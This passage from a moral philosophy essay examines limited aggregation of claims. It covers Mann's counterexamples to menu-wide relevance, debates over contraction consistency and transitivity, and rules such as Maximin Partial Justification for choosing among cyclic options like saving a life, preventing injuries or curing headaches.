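Mann's second objection concerns the idea of a claim itself. Suppose a person would be in perfect health under one option, have a headache under another, and die under a third. If the agent chooses the first option, has she saved this person from death or from a headache? This question often arises when there are three options, but never when there are only two, since each person then has at most two possible levels of well-being.

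An agent who uses menu-wide relevance needs a single measure of each claim's strength before she can decide whether the claim counts. This requires a baseline level of well-being from which to measure. Mann tests three baselines: the person's worst level on the menu, the next level below the one they would have, and their best level on the menu. To keep the arithmetic simple, she gives no extra weight to the badly off.

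Her test for the first baseline is *Apocalyptic Life for Headaches*. There is one person whose life is in danger and a million others, with these levels of well-being:

| Option | The one person | Each of the million |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 (full health) | 99 (headache) |
| B | 0 (dead) | 100 (full health) |
| C | 0 (dead) | 0 (dead) |

A headache is a loss of one point out of a hundred here, so the threshold must be above 0.01 to keep headaches from counting against a death. A threshold of 0.15 works for all of Mann's examples. If only A and B were available, the agent would face the familiar choice between a life and a million headaches, and should choose A. In C everyone dies, and it seems that adding this option should change nothing.

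If we measure claims from the worst level on the menu, each of the million has a claim of strength 99 to A and 100 to B, because they would all die under C. These claims are as strong as the one person's claim, or nearly so, so they all count. A's total is 100 plus 99 million, or 99,000,100, and B's is 100 million. B wins by 999,900, so the agent must cure the headaches and let the one person die.

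A Pareto rule would remove C before the agent measured any claims, because A is better than C for everyone. Mann blocks this by adding one survivor, who has a headache under A and B but is fully healthy under C. C is now best for someone, so it stays on the menu, and the agent must still choose B.

A defender could also accept the verdict, on the grounds that the million now face death if nobody helps them. Mann thinks this reply has serious problems. The judgement that the agent should save the one life seems just as strong with C available as without it. And the agent could justify choosing B over A only by saying that it spares the million a headache. People who hold that headaches don't count against a death cannot accept that justification.

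The second baseline is the next level down, so an option satisfies one claim for each step between the levels possible for a person. In the apocalyptic case, B satisfies two claims for each of the million: one of strength 99, to be alive with a headache rather than dead, and one of strength 1, to be free of the headache. The claim of strength 1 is too weak to count, so B's total is 99 million. A's is still 99,000,100, so the agent saves the life.

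This baseline fails when an agent can help someone to many different degrees. In *Life Increments for Headaches*, she can either cure a million people's headaches and let one person die, or leave the headaches and bring that person to any whole-number level of health from 1 to 100. The ninety-nine options short of full health divide the person's claim to life into a hundred claims of strength 1. Restoring full health satisfies all hundred, but curing the headaches satisfies a million claims of the same strength. Since the claims are equally strong, they all count, and she must cure the headaches.

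Extra weight for the badly off would strengthen the lowest steps, perhaps enough to exclude the headaches. Mann replies that one could make those steps smaller to compensate. The Pareto rule would exclude the halfway measures, because full health is better for the person than any of them and no worse for anyone else. But Mann's trick with the survivor also works against this rule. If each halfway measure also cured the headache of one further person, whom no other option would help, the rule could not exclude any of them, and the million headaches would still win.

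The third baseline is the best level a person could have had. Brown sets out limited aggregation in terms of harms, measuring a person's harm under an option by how far she falls below that level. The agent chooses the option with the smallest sum of relevant harms. When each person has only two possible levels, this gives the same verdicts as adding up satisfied claims. It also handles the apocalyptic case well. A harms each of the million by only 1, which doesn't count against the harm of 100 that the one person suffers under B and C. A therefore has no relevant harms, and the agent chooses it.

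Against this baseline, Mann offers *Competing Small Improvements*, which again involves one person and a million others:

| Option | Level of the one person | Level of each of the million | Harm to the one person | Harm to each of the million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.99999 | 100 | 90.00001 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If A and B are the only options, A is clearly better, because B gives one very badly off person a hundred-thousandth of a point and leaves a million people ten points worse off each. But C is also on the menu, and the one person would be in full health under C, so A now counts as harming her by 90.00001. A harm of 10 is only about 0.11 times as large, so with a threshold of 0.15, the million harms under B don't count. The relevant harms then sum to 90.00001 under A, 90 under B and 100 million under C. B has the smallest total, so the agent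 must choose it.

Mann says that the larger harm seems bound to make the smaller ones irrelevant, but with these figures that depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, a harm of 10 would count and the agent would choose A. But if the million were at 99 under B instead of 90, the ratio would be about 0.011, and the agent would again choose B at any threshold above that. Making the impairment smaller still would give the same result at lower thresholds.

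These problems don't arise for an agent who compares options in pairs and measures claims separately for each pair. In all three examples, the option that seems right defeats every other. Mann believes that any menu-wide definition of a claim will face similar counterexamples. Three failed baselines don't prove this, but her explanation of the failures is persuasive. In the apocalyptic case, A leaves the million with headaches when compared with B but saves their lives when compared with C, so a single figure for the strength of their claims has to leave out one of these facts.

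### Keeping to simple cases

A defender of menu-wide relevance might reply that all these counterexamples lie outside ARC's official scope. In the case with 999 injuries, C satisfies both relevant and irrelevant claims, and in the three baseline examples, some people have more than two possible levels. As with Brown's rotating levels, the reply is correct, but it means the rule applies to few real policies.

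Van Gils, more pessimistic still, holds that any version of limited aggregation works only when there are at most two groups of competing claimants. He advises followers of Scanlon to give up their intuitions about one person against many and adopt a view that handles any number of groups. Mann's counterexamples don't support quite so general a conclusion. Her original case has three groups, and menu-wide relevance selects the option that Mann herself thinks the agent should choose.

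## Whether a choice that changes with the menu is inconsistent

Under menu-wide relevance, the agent in Mann's original case should prevent the injuries (B) if she could also prevent the death (A), but cure the headaches (C) if she could not. As Voorhoeve notes, Norcross, Parfit and Halstead object that this pattern violates contraction consistency, which they regard as a principle of rational choice. If they are right, no values could make sense of these choices. That is a stronger objection than calling the pattern bizarre, since people can pursue strange values consistently.

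### The case for contraction consistency

One might argue that B keeps all its properties when A drops off the menu, that permissibility depends only on an option's properties, and that B must therefore remain permissible. This proves too much. Under full aggregation, the agent may choose B when the only alternative is A but not when it is C, although B is the same both times. Permissibility depends on how an option compares with its alternatives, so the argument needs more careful premises:

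- *Unchanged Options*: Removing one option from a menu does not change the others.
- *Independent Comparison*: Whether one option defeats another depends only on what those two options are like.
- *No Defeater*: The agent may choose an option just when no other option on the menu defeats it.

Suppose the agent may choose B from {A, B, C}. By No Defeater, C does not defeat B. By Independent Comparison, removing A does not change this, so the agent may also choose B from {B, C}. The same reasoning works for any menu, because removing options can't add a defeater.

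Full aggregation fits all three premises, since each option has a fixed total. A defender of ARC who keeps the cycle has to reject at least one premise, or else no option is permissible. She could reject Independent Comparison and say that C defeats B only when no life is at stake, or reject Unchanged Options and say that C becomes a different option once A is available.

Campbell Brown's formal version of the charge combines a condition he calls General Contraction Consistency with a thesis he calls Intrinsicalism. Intrinsicalism is roughly the view that only the intrinsic features of the options bear on what the agent may do. It rules out both ways of answering the charge, because whether A is available is not an intrinsic feature of B or C.

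Intrinsicalism is open to doubt. Walking home past a lake is callous if someone is drowning and the walker could save him, and blameless if she could not. It is natural to describe her act partly by what she could have done instead. A defender of Intrinsicalism can reply that walking home is the same act in both cases, but compares badly with a rescue when one is possible. Examples like this make it reasonable, but not mandatory, to reject Intrinsicalism.

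### Slices of cake

The economist Amartya Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as objectives, values or norms. A choice, such as taking a slice of cake, is not a statement, so it cannot contradict another choice by itself. Two choices conflict only given some view of what the person is trying to do.

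One of his examples is a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered a small slice and a medium one, she takes the small one. When the host adds a large slice, she takes the medium one. She chooses the medium slice from three but not from two, so she violates contraction consistency. Her choices make sense if she wants as much cake as she can have without taking the largest slice, though not if she simply wants as much as possible.

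R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave a different kind of example earlier, in 1957. A diner orders salmon rather than steak, then switches to steak on hearing that the restaurant also serves snails and frogs' legs. He takes the longer menu as evidence that the kitchen is good and will cook a steak well. Sen's cake example is closer to ARC, because the guest learns nothing about the medium slice when the large one is added, and an agent who follows ARC already knows what each option will bring.

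Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, respond to Sen by defining a kind of rationality that is conditional on a norm. The basic idea is easy to apply here. The guest ranks the slices by size, and a norm against greed removes the largest slice from each menu. She then takes the best of what remains. In Mann's original case, an agent who follows ARC can do something similar. She ranks the options by their full sums, so that C comes first, B second and A last. But a norm forbids her to choose C when she could save a life:

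| Menu | What the norm removes | Best remaining option by full sum |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | nothing | B |
| {B, C} | nothing | C |
| {A, C} | C | A |
| {A, B, C} | C | B |

ARC gives these same verdicts. They follow from a single ranking and a single norm, so the agent has an intelligible aim. Anyone who still objects has to explain what is wrong with the norm.

The method works less well for Mann's later case, in which C prevents 999 injuries and cures a million headaches, while B prevents 1,000 injuries. Under ARC with menu-wide relevance, the agent should choose C from {A, C} but B from {A, B, C}. A norm that removed C whenever a life was at stake would also remove it from {A, C}, where the agent is supposed to choose it. To match these verdicts, the norm would have to forbid C only when A and B are both available. It is hard to see what such a norm could protect, since a life is at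 stake on both menus.

### Satisficing and good manners

Brown thinks that ARC gains no support from comparisons with etiquette or with satisficing, another familiar way of choosing. A satisficer looks for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. Similarly, an agent following ARC makes sure that the claims she satisfies are close enough in strength to the strongest one, and then chooses the greatest sum. Neither comparison is hopeless, but there are good reasons to agree with Brown.

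Imagine a tenant who wants the cheapest flat that is comfortable enough:

| Flat | Comfort | Monthly rent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2,000 |
| B | 7 | 1,200 |
| C | 5 | 800 |

Suppose first that "comfortable enough" means a score of at least 6. She then takes B when all three flats are available, and she still takes it when A is gone. Her choices fit a fixed ranking of B first, A second and C last, and they satisfy contraction consistency.

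Now suppose that comfortable enough means at least 70 per cent as comfortable as the best flat on offer. When all three flats are available, a flat needs a score of at least 7, so she takes B. When A is gone, a flat needs only 4.9, so she takes C. Between A and C, she takes A. Her choices follow the same pattern as ARC's, with the strength of the claims in place of comfort and their sum in place of low rent. Her pairwise choices also form the same cycle.

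But a critic would question the moving standard. If C is comfortable enough to live in, why should it stop being so because someone has listed a luxury flat that the tenant won't rent? A satisficer with a moving standard shares ARC's pattern of choices, so it faces the same objection as ARC. A fixed standard is sensible for a satisficer but gives ARC no support, because a fixed standard for claims would be the kind of sharp cutoff that limited aggregation was supposed to avoid.

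The defender can reply that a dying person has a claim on the agent, which the tenant cannot say of a luxury flat. This may explain why the standard should change when a life is at stake. However, the explanation comes from Voorhoeve's argument about respect, and satisficing adds nothing to it.

Good manners are a better model, because other people's presence can make it greedy to take a slice of cake. But Sen's guest bears the loss herself when she follows the norm, since she gets less cake. When an agent follows the norm against choosing C, a million other people keep their headaches, and the dying person gains nothing because the agent then chooses B. People are usually free to accept a loss to show respect for someone, but imposing that loss on third parties needs a further justification, which the cake example doesn't provide.

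### Describing an option by what it passes over

Voorhoeve prefers to deny Unchanged Options. In *Vaulting Intuition*, Voorhoeve (2013) says that principles of rational choice specify formal relations between values and choices, but not which values to have. To check whether a moral view violates these principles, one must therefore describe the options by all the features the view treats as grounds for choice. ARC treats the relevance of a claim as such a ground, so curing headaches when the claims of the people who have them are relevant is a different option from curing headaches when those claims are not.

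He takes the method from John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991). Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look cyclic, but they form a ranking if staying at home counts as two options. Maurice thinks it is cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering, but not when he could visit Rome. He ranks staying at home instead of visiting Rome first, then visiting Rome, then mountaineering, and staying at home instead of mountaineering last.

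Mann's original case works in the same way. Let C⁺ mean curing the headaches when nobody's life is at stake, and C⁻ mean curing them when the agent could have saved a life. ARC's verdicts then fit the ranking C⁺, B, A, C⁻, from best to worst. The agent chooses B from {A, B, C⁻}. Without A, her menu is {B, C⁺}, and she chooses C⁺. Contraction consistency doesn't apply, because removing A from {A, B, C⁻} leaves {B, C⁻}, not {B, C⁺}. She could never face {B, C⁻}, since C⁻ exists only where a life is at stake.

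One objection is that this move works for any choice function. If each option is described as "choosing this from that menu", every option appears on exactly one menu, so no two choices can conflict. Suppose an official prevents injuries rather than cure headaches, but cures headaches instead whenever the list also includes new street lamps, which she always rejects. She could claim that curing headaches when she might have bought street lamps is a different act from curing headaches when she could not. Broome himself warns that if options could be redescribed without limit, transitivity would rule nothing out. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, also criticizes attempts to protect requirements of rationality from counterexamples in this way.

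Broome's solution is to count two descriptions as different options only if the difference between them justifies a preference. Someone who doesn't care whether street lamps were available has no reason to distinguish the official's two acts, and it is hard to imagine why anyone should care, so the official's choices remain inconsistent. Maurice's case is less clear. His preference might be justified if declining to climb a mountain really is cowardly, but it might not be if his fear of cowardice is foolish.

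Whether ARC passes Broome's test depends on one's view of limited aggregation. An agent who chooses C⁻ leaves someone to die for the sake of headaches, and an agent who chooses C⁺ does not. Anyone attracted to limited aggregation will find this a good reason to prefer C⁺. A utilitarian won't, because she thinks that each headache matters just as much in both cases. Broome's test can't settle their disagreement, because to apply it they must first decide whether the difference matters, which is the moral question they already disagreed about. Broome himself criticizes ARC.

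*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory (2017)* argues that standard decision theory already assumes a description of the problem that captures everything relevant to the agent. The theory therefore can't be used to judge whether that description is legitimate, so it doesn't give a neutral answer to whether a choice that changes with the menu is inconsistent.

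Still, the test has some force even for people who accept limited aggregation. In Mann's case with 999 injuries, redescription again turns the verdicts of menu-wide relevance into a ranking: C without a life at stake, then B, then C with a life at stake, then A. But the agent needs a reason to rank C lower when a life is at stake, and Mann's reply about respect applies again, because the 999 injuries alone justify leaving the person to die. A defender could insist that the headaches lose their weight when a life is at stake, but that would restate the rule without giving a reason for it.

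So redescription answers the charge of inconsistency where there is an independent reason to care about the difference. There seems to be such a reason in Mann's original case, but it is much harder to find one in her later case.

### Whether the test of relevance survives a third group

Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that ARC's cyclic pattern of choice causes two problems, and that Voorhoeve's attempt to solve them fails. She accepts that redescription yields at least one best option on every feasible menu. Part of her case is that other people could use a money pump to exploit an agent with cyclic preferences. Van Gils sums up her objection as the claim that Voorhoeve's test of relevance is implausible when there are three or more groups.

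The test is harder to apply when there is a third group. When a life competes only with headaches, saving the life is easy to justify to everyone. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, points out that if a person may not put her own headache first, she can hardly complain when a stranger with no special concern for her doesn't do so either.

With all three groups on the menu, the agent can't finish the argument in this way, because she isn't going to save the life. A person with a headache might say that she accepts losing to the dying person but is in fact losing to people with serious injuries. On the illustrative figures, her claim is relevant to theirs, so the agent would be permitted to put it first if nobody's life were at stake. Everyone agrees that the life has priority over the headaches, but the agent is acting on the priority of the injuries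 over the headaches, which not everyone accepts.

Voorhoeve answers that if this person had to choose alone among her own headache, a stranger's injury and a stranger's life, she still couldn't permissibly cure her headache, because she could save the life instead. The option of saving the life would limit her choice just as it limits the agent's. This is a reasonable defence of the verdict that the agent may not choose C, but unanimity alone can't make B the right choice. Choosing alone, she would have to save the life, and the agent's reason for choosing B instead comes from the number of people with injuries.

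Redescription lets the agent label the headaches irrelevant whenever a life is at stake, but this doesn't help with this difficulty, because the test still has to justify the label.

### Better outcomes and required choices

The arguments so far concern what an agent should choose, but there is a separate dispute about which outcomes are better. Most philosophers think that "better than" must be transitive, and many regard this as too obvious to need an argument. Temkin disagrees, and at least half of his 2012 book *Rethinking the Good* consists of what he calls spectrum arguments against transitivity.

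One of these has the same structure as Brown's series of slightly smaller harms, and runs from one young person's terminal illness down to an enormous number of headaches. Temkin accepts the pairwise judgements as judgements about which outcome is better all things considered. He explains them by saying that goodness is sometimes "essentially comparative", meaning that how good an outcome is can depend on what it is compared with.

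He contrasts this with the Internal Aspects View, on which an outcome's goodness depends only on its internal features. This view in effect gives each outcome a score before any comparison, and if the scores are numbers, the ranking has to be transitive. *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View (2014)* concedes that Temkin's arguments are too strong for anyone to keep taking the view for granted, but maintains that we need not abandon it.

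Voorhoeve questions Temkin's claim that common-sense morality supports his judgements. The only relevant study Voorhoeve knew of in 2013 found that a minority of respondents accepted both of the judgements needed for the cycle. Psychological research also suggests that people tend to undervalue saving large numbers from harm, which might lead them to dismiss a billion headaches too quickly.

Voorhoeve argues that even someone who accepts the judgements can hold that "better than" is transitive. On a reading he finds in Frances Kamm's work, the agent has to save the life because it would be disrespectful to cure headaches instead. This is a reason to choose saving the life, but it need not make the outcome better. If the agent sometimes ought to choose an outcome that isn't the best, a cycle in what she ought to choose doesn't imply a cycle in what is better.

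A defender who takes this way out has to say which outcome is better. If she ranks outcomes by the full sum of claims, it would be better to let the person die and cure the headaches, yet she must tell the agent to prevent that outcome. This position is familiar to people who already believe in duties that don't aim at the best results, but it won't appeal to those who reject the trade because they think it makes things worse.

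Such people can instead build relevance into the value of outcomes. They could say that passing over a much stronger claim for much weaker ones is bad in itself, or that satisfying the greatest sum of relevant claims is always worth more than satisfying any number of irrelevant ones. Redescription then gives the transitive ranking C⁺, B, A, C⁻. By transitivity, C⁺ is also better than C⁻, even though no agent could face a choice between them. Voorhoeve sees nothing incoherent in this, since it makes sense to say that curing headaches is better when it doesn't mean passing over a dying person.

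Temkin replies that transitivity then "fails to apply" to the original options. He also thinks that redescription sacrifices what makes transitivity useful in practice, which is that it lets us find the best option by comparing pairs in turn, without considering the rest of the menu. Voorhoeve answers that transitivity does apply to the redescribed options, and that its main point is to prevent cases in which every option is worse than some other.

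He adds that pairwise comparison still works once the agent has described the options properly. Suppose a spectrum begins with a death, and only the claims in the first nine options are relevant to it. Each of these nine is better than the one before, and the death takes priority over everything from the tenth option onwards. The ninth option is therefore the best, and the agent can find it by comparing pairs. A utilitarian could compare pairs without knowing what else was available, but this agent must first look over the whole menu to see which claims count.

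## Choosing from a cycle when claims count only pairwise

Under pairwise relevance, a claim is a reason to choose one option rather than another only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim to that other option. In Mann's original case, the headaches are therefore a reason to choose C rather than B, but not C rather than A.

She explains this with Jonathan Dancy's distinction between outweighing a reason and disabling it. An outweighed reason keeps its weight, but a disabled reason loses all of it. The death disables the headaches as reasons against A and leaves them intact as reasons against B. An agent therefore has to weigh the options two at a time, because no single total can express the case for C, which is 100,000 against B and zero against A.

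This is often enough. If only one option is undefeated, the agent should choose it, because she can justify choosing it over each alternative in turn. If several options are undefeated, she may choose any of them. In Mann's case with 999 injuries and a million headaches, C defeats both alternatives, so she should choose C. But on the menu {A, B, C} from the original case, every option loses to another, so she needs a further rule.

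### Permitting every option in the cycle

Campbell Brown proposes a rule called *transitive closure maximization*. The agent starts with the pairwise verdicts and extends them along chains. If X is at least as choiceworthy as Y, and Y is at least as choiceworthy as Z, she also counts X as at least as choiceworthy as Z, regardless of how X and Z compare directly. She may then choose any option that is at least as choiceworthy as every other in this extended sense.

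In the original case, A defeats C and C defeats B, so A now counts as at least as choiceworthy as B, even though B defeats A directly. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs, so the agent may choose any of the three options. When only two options are available, she must still choose the winner, because a longer chain would require a third option.

Brown gives two arguments for the rule. First, the options seem to be morally on a par, because each beats one alternative and loses to another. Second, the rule satisfies his condition of expansion consistency, which menu-wide relevance violates.

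Work on voting suggests a third argument. In *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, Brandt and Harrenstein (2009) study the condition that removing impermissible options should not change the set of permissible ones. In a three-option cycle, only a rule that permits all three options can satisfy this condition. If a rule permitted only B from {A, B, C}, removing A should leave B as the only permissible option, but the agent must choose C from {B, C}. If it permitted A and B, removing C should leave both permissible, but she must choose B from {A, B}. By symmetry, no other selection of one or two options works either.

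Brown's rule satisfies this condition on every menu, so it avoids one of the original complaints about limited aggregation, that an option nobody would pick can change the choice. It still violates contraction consistency, because the agent may choose A from all three options but not from {A, B}.

Mann objects that Brown's rule permits the agent to cure headaches and let someone die. People who accept limited aggregation do so largely because they think this is wrong, and it seems just as wrong when the agent could also have prevented some injuries. One could reply for Brown that full aggregation is worse, since it *requires* her to cure the headaches. But it is still odd that his rule forbids her to choose C from {A, C} and permits it once B is available, even though choosing C does nothing for the people with injuries.

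Any rule that uses only the pairwise rankings has the same problem. If we relabel A as B, B as C and C as A, the pattern of wins and losses stays the same, so such a rule must treat the three options alike unless it favours one because of its name. To forbid C, the agent needs to know more than which option defeats which.

### Removing options outside the top cycle

On larger menus, the rankings alone can narrow the choice. The *Schwartz set*, named after Thomas Schwartz, is the smallest set of options such that nothing outside it defeats anything inside it. If there are several such sets, the Schwartz set is their union. When A, B and C form a cycle and each defeats three further options, the Schwartz set is {A, B, C}, and it is hard to see how the agent could justify choosing anything else. But the Schwartz set doesn't help her choose among A, B and C.

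The Schwartz set differs from the set that Brown's rule permits only when there are ties. Mann describes an option D that ties with A and loses to B and C. With the illustrative strengths, D could be saving ten people from serious injury, whose claims sum to 100, the same as the claim in A. Brown's rule permits D because a chain runs from D through A and C to B. The Schwartz set excludes D because it doesn't defeat anything. Excluding D seems right, since the agent could prevent a hundred serious injuries instead of ten.

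However, if D prevents one more injury, saving eleven people, it defeats A by 110 to 100 and joins the Schwartz set. It does so even if the eleven are among the hundred whom B would save, in which case B is better than D for 89 people and worse for nobody. Membership of the Schwartz set is therefore not enough to make an option permissible.

The *uncovered set*, which Brandt and Harrenstein consider an attractive rule for majority voting, does exclude D here. Under this rule, the agent discards an option if another option defeats it and does at least as well against every other option. B defeats D, and both defeat A and lose to C. But the uncovered set still contains A, B and C, as it must if it depends only on rankings.

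### Choosing the narrowest defeat

A natural next step is to compare the margins by which options lose. Voting theorists have long had a rule that does this for elections in which majorities form a cycle. Under the *maximin* or *minimax* rule, the winner is the candidate whose worst defeat is the narrowest. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice*, trace it to Condorcet in 1785. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) shows that, with three candidates, any voting rule satisfying certain axioms must choose from among the minimax winners.

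With this pedigree, the rule looks like a good candidate for moral cycles too. Mann tests it on the original case, using the same strengths of 100, 10 and 0.1:

| Option | Loses to | Sums | Margin of defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (one death) | B | 1,000 against 100 | 900 |
| B (100 serious injuries) | C | 100,000 against 1,000 | 99,000 |
| C (1,000,000 headaches) | A | 100 against 0 | 100 |

C loses by the smallest margin, so the agent would have to cure the headaches. C also wins by the largest margin, so a rule that favoured large wins would choose it too.

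The rule works better in elections because each ballot that ranks the candidates counts in every contest between them, which gives the margins a common meaning. Under limited aggregation, the headaches don't count in the contest between A and C, so the margin reflects only the strength of the single claim in A. It stays at 100 whether C cures a million headaches or a billion. This is the smallest margin in the cycle, even though none of the losing side's claims count.

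One could measure defeats by ratio instead. B defeats A by ten to one, C defeats B by a hundred to one, and A defeats C by a hundred to nothing. A's defeat is now the mildest, so the agent would save the life. But if C cured only 50,000 headaches, it would defeat B by five to one. B's defeat would then be the mildest, and the agent would prevent the injuries. Oddly, whether she saves the life or prevents the injuries would depend on the number of headaches, which she leaves uncured in either case.

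### Maximin Partial Justification

Mann's own rule also depends on how each option loses, but not on the size of the winning side. She introduces it with three boxers, each of whom has beaten one opponent and lost to the other. Two of the losses were judges' decisions and the third was a knockout. Boxers can fight only in pairs, and their win-loss records don't single out a champion. But the boxer who was knocked out seems to have the weakest case for the title.

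In the same way, C's defeat by A seems worse than the other defeats. If the agent chooses A, which B defeats, she can answer that she saved a life, and this has weight against B even though it isn't enough. If she chooses B, she can tell the people with headaches that she prevented a hundred serious injuries. If she chooses C, she has nothing to say to the dying person, because headaches don't count against his claim.

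Mann calls the total strength of the claims that an option can still offer against one that defeats it its *partial justification*. She builds a general rule from this idea, called *Maximin Partial Justification*:

1. If nothing defeats some option, choose it. If there are several such options, choose any of them.
2. Otherwise, set aside every option outside the Schwartz set.
3. For each remaining option, list the remaining options that defeat it. For each of these, add up the strengths of the first option's claims that are relevant to it.
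4. Take the smallest of these sums as the option's score.
5. Choose the option with the highest score.

When the menu is {A, B, C}, each option loses exactly once, so the fourth step has no effect. A scores 100 against B, B scores 1,000 against C, and C scores 0 against A, so the agent should choose B. Extra headaches in C would not change this, because B's score depends only on the injuries that B prevents.

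The fourth step matters on larger menus. In Mann's most elaborate example, the agent has six options:

| Option | What the agent does | Sum of strengths | Loses to | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | saves one person from death | 100 | B, C | 100 |
| B | saves 100 people from serious injury | 1,000 | C, D, E | 1,000 |
| C | saves 200 people from serious injury | 2,000 | D, E | 2,000 |
| D | cures 1,000,000 headaches | 100,000 | A, E | 0 |
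| E | cures 2,000,000 headaches | 200,000 | A | 0 |
| F | cures one headache | 0.1 | A, B, C, D, E | – |

Every option loses at least once, so the first step doesn't settle the choice. The second step removes F, which defeats nothing. The other five must stay because each defeats some option that the set has to include. B defeats A, so B stays even though C helps twice as many people with the same injury.

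D shows why an option's score should be its smallest partial justification. A million headaches count in D's favour against E, for a sum of 100,000, but they count for nothing against A. If the agent used the largest sum instead, D would win with 100,000, while E, which cures twice as many headaches, would score zero because it loses only to A. She would then have to cure a million headaches rather than two million. With the smallest sum, D and E both score zero and she chooses C, as one would expect, because the five options left after the second step are the original case with a doubled version of B and of C.

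Mann's rule measures a defeat by how much the agent can say to the people with claims to the option that defeats her choice, and adding to their side doesn't change what she can say on hers. Mann acknowledges that this can look strange, since nobody would judge how badly a basketball team lost from its own points alone. But the rule doesn't measure how decisively one option beats another.

### Contraction consistency again

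Mann's rule still violates contraction consistency. The agent should choose B from {A, B, C}, but C from {B, C}, where nothing defeats C. Any other rule that keeps the three verdicts and always permits something must also violate the principle.

Mann's reason for violating it differs from Voorhoeve's. He denies Unchanged Options, the premise that removing one option doesn't change the others. Mann finds this a convincing defence of menu-wide relevance against the charge of inconsistency, but it fits badly with her own rule, which assumes that C still defeats B when A is on the menu. She can keep Unchanged Options and drop No Defeater instead, since in a cycle the agent must choose an option that another defeats.

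Mann's rule has a drawback. Suppose someone with a headache asks the agent why she prevented the injuries. With menu-wide relevance, she can say that headaches carry no weight when a life is at stake. With Mann's rule, she has to admit that the headaches count against the injuries and outweigh them, and that she didn't cure them because she couldn't have justified it to the dying person, whom she didn't save either. An agent who knows that she won't save the life still needs to find out whether she could, so the complaint that Norcross, Parfit and Halstead make about ARC applies here too.

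Ties aside, the two approaches agree in the simplest cases, where everyone in a group has the same stake and nobody belongs to two groups. An option whose claims are too weak to count against the strongest claim on the menu loses to the option with that claim and can't score above zero. If an option's claims are strong enough to count against the strongest claim, they also count against every other claim, so its score in a cycle is its full sum. Both rules therefore select the largest sum among options whose claims can count against the strongest. If there is an undefeated option, it is the one with that sum.

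The disagreement is therefore about cases outside ARC's official scope. Mann's rule has a clear advantage there because it gives the right answer in all her counterexamples to menu-wide relevance. Each of those menus has an undefeated option, so the agent stops at the first step.

Mixed groups can also form cycles, however, and the later steps then do less well. Suppose the agent has these options, each of which helps different people:

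- A: save 100 people from death.
- B: save 1,001 people from serious injury.
- C: save 999 people from serious injury and 1,000,000 from headaches.

B defeats A by 10,010 to 10,000. The headaches count when C is compared with B but not when C is compared with A, so C defeats B by 109,990 to 10,010 and A defeats C by 10,000 to 9,990. The scores are 10,000 for A, 10,010 for B and 9,990 for C, so the agent must choose B. She leaves a million people with headaches to prevent two additional serious injuries, because the menu includes an option to save lives, which she doesn't choose. Menu-wide relevance gives the same verdict.

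This case looks much like Mann's own counterexample to menu-wide relevance, but it is less damaging. In her case C defeated every alternative, whereas here it loses to A, so an agent who chose C would fail to save a hundred people and have slightly too little justification to offer them. The difference is small, though. If C prevented one more serious injury, it would tie with A and nothing would defeat it. The agent would then have to choose C, and a million headaches, which had made no difference, would decide the choice.

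Other philosophers who work on mixed groups make relevance even more fine-grained. Victor Tadros argues that a claim can count against one claim in a competing group but not against another in the same group. *Relevance Rides Again?* examines a view called Local Relevance and develops it more precisely as "Sequential Claims-Matching". Views like these might change some pairwise verdicts in cases with mixed groups, but finer distinctions within groups can't remove the original cycle, because everyone in each of its groups has the same stake. Someone who accepts the cycle's three verdicts still needs a rule for choosing from all three options.

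### Do menu-wide reasons return by the back door?

In its final step, Mann's rule assigns each option a single score, and the agent must choose the option with the highest score. This score looks like the kind of total that she said an agent could not have.

She answers that the score comes from pairwise reasons and summarizes how an option did in its worst contest. Suppose three boxers fight each other in pairs, and the judges give the title to whoever suffered the least serious defeat. The judges have compared all three boxers, but each fight involved only two. A contest with menu-wide relevance would be more like putting all three in the ring together.

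This is a good answer to the charge that the two views are the same. They give different verdicts in the case with 999 injuries because headaches can count against B without counting against A. It is less clear that Mann has explained why the scores should matter. The score for A measures what the agent can say to the people with injuries, and the score for B measures what she can say to the people with headaches. She owes each group its own answer, and giving one group a better answer does not console the other.

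Mann grants that we would not normally weigh such reasons against each other, but she sees no obstacle to comparing them. Limited aggregation already needs a common scale for different people's stakes, and the agent can use that scale to say that the case for B against C is stronger than the case for A against B. This shows that the comparison makes sense, but not that it should decide the choice. She argues that it should mainly because this fits our judgements about the cases and a plausible idea of what an agent in a cycle has to justify.

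A critic who finds this unconvincing needs an alternative. Permitting all three options lets the agent cure headaches while someone dies, and choosing the option that loses by the smallest margin requires her to do so. Of these ways of choosing from the cycle, only Mann's leads to B without changing the pairwise reasons.

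## What a transitive ranking would have to give up

Anyone who dislikes all these ways of choosing from a cycle can try to avoid cycles altogether, which would require a single ranking of the options that stays the same whatever else is available. Such a ranking is *complete* if, for any two options, it either places one above the other or treats them as tied.

In Mann's original case, no complete and transitive ranking can match all three pairwise verdicts (B over A, C over B, A over C), because any two of them imply the opposite of the third. If C ranks above B and B above A, for instance, C ranks above A. These are the rankings with a familiar rationale:

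| Ranking, best first | Verdicts lost | A rule that gives this ranking |
|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | A over C | full aggregation |
| A, C, B | B over A | a fixed boundary between death and serious injury |
| B, A, C | C over B | a fixed boundary between serious injury and headaches |
| A, B, C | B over A, C over B | always satisfying the strongest claim |

The two remaining orders also lose two verdicts each. Ties don't help, since all three verdicts are strict.

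### Letting the headaches win

Full aggregation, even with extra weight for the badly off, gives up the verdict that makes limited aggregation attractive.

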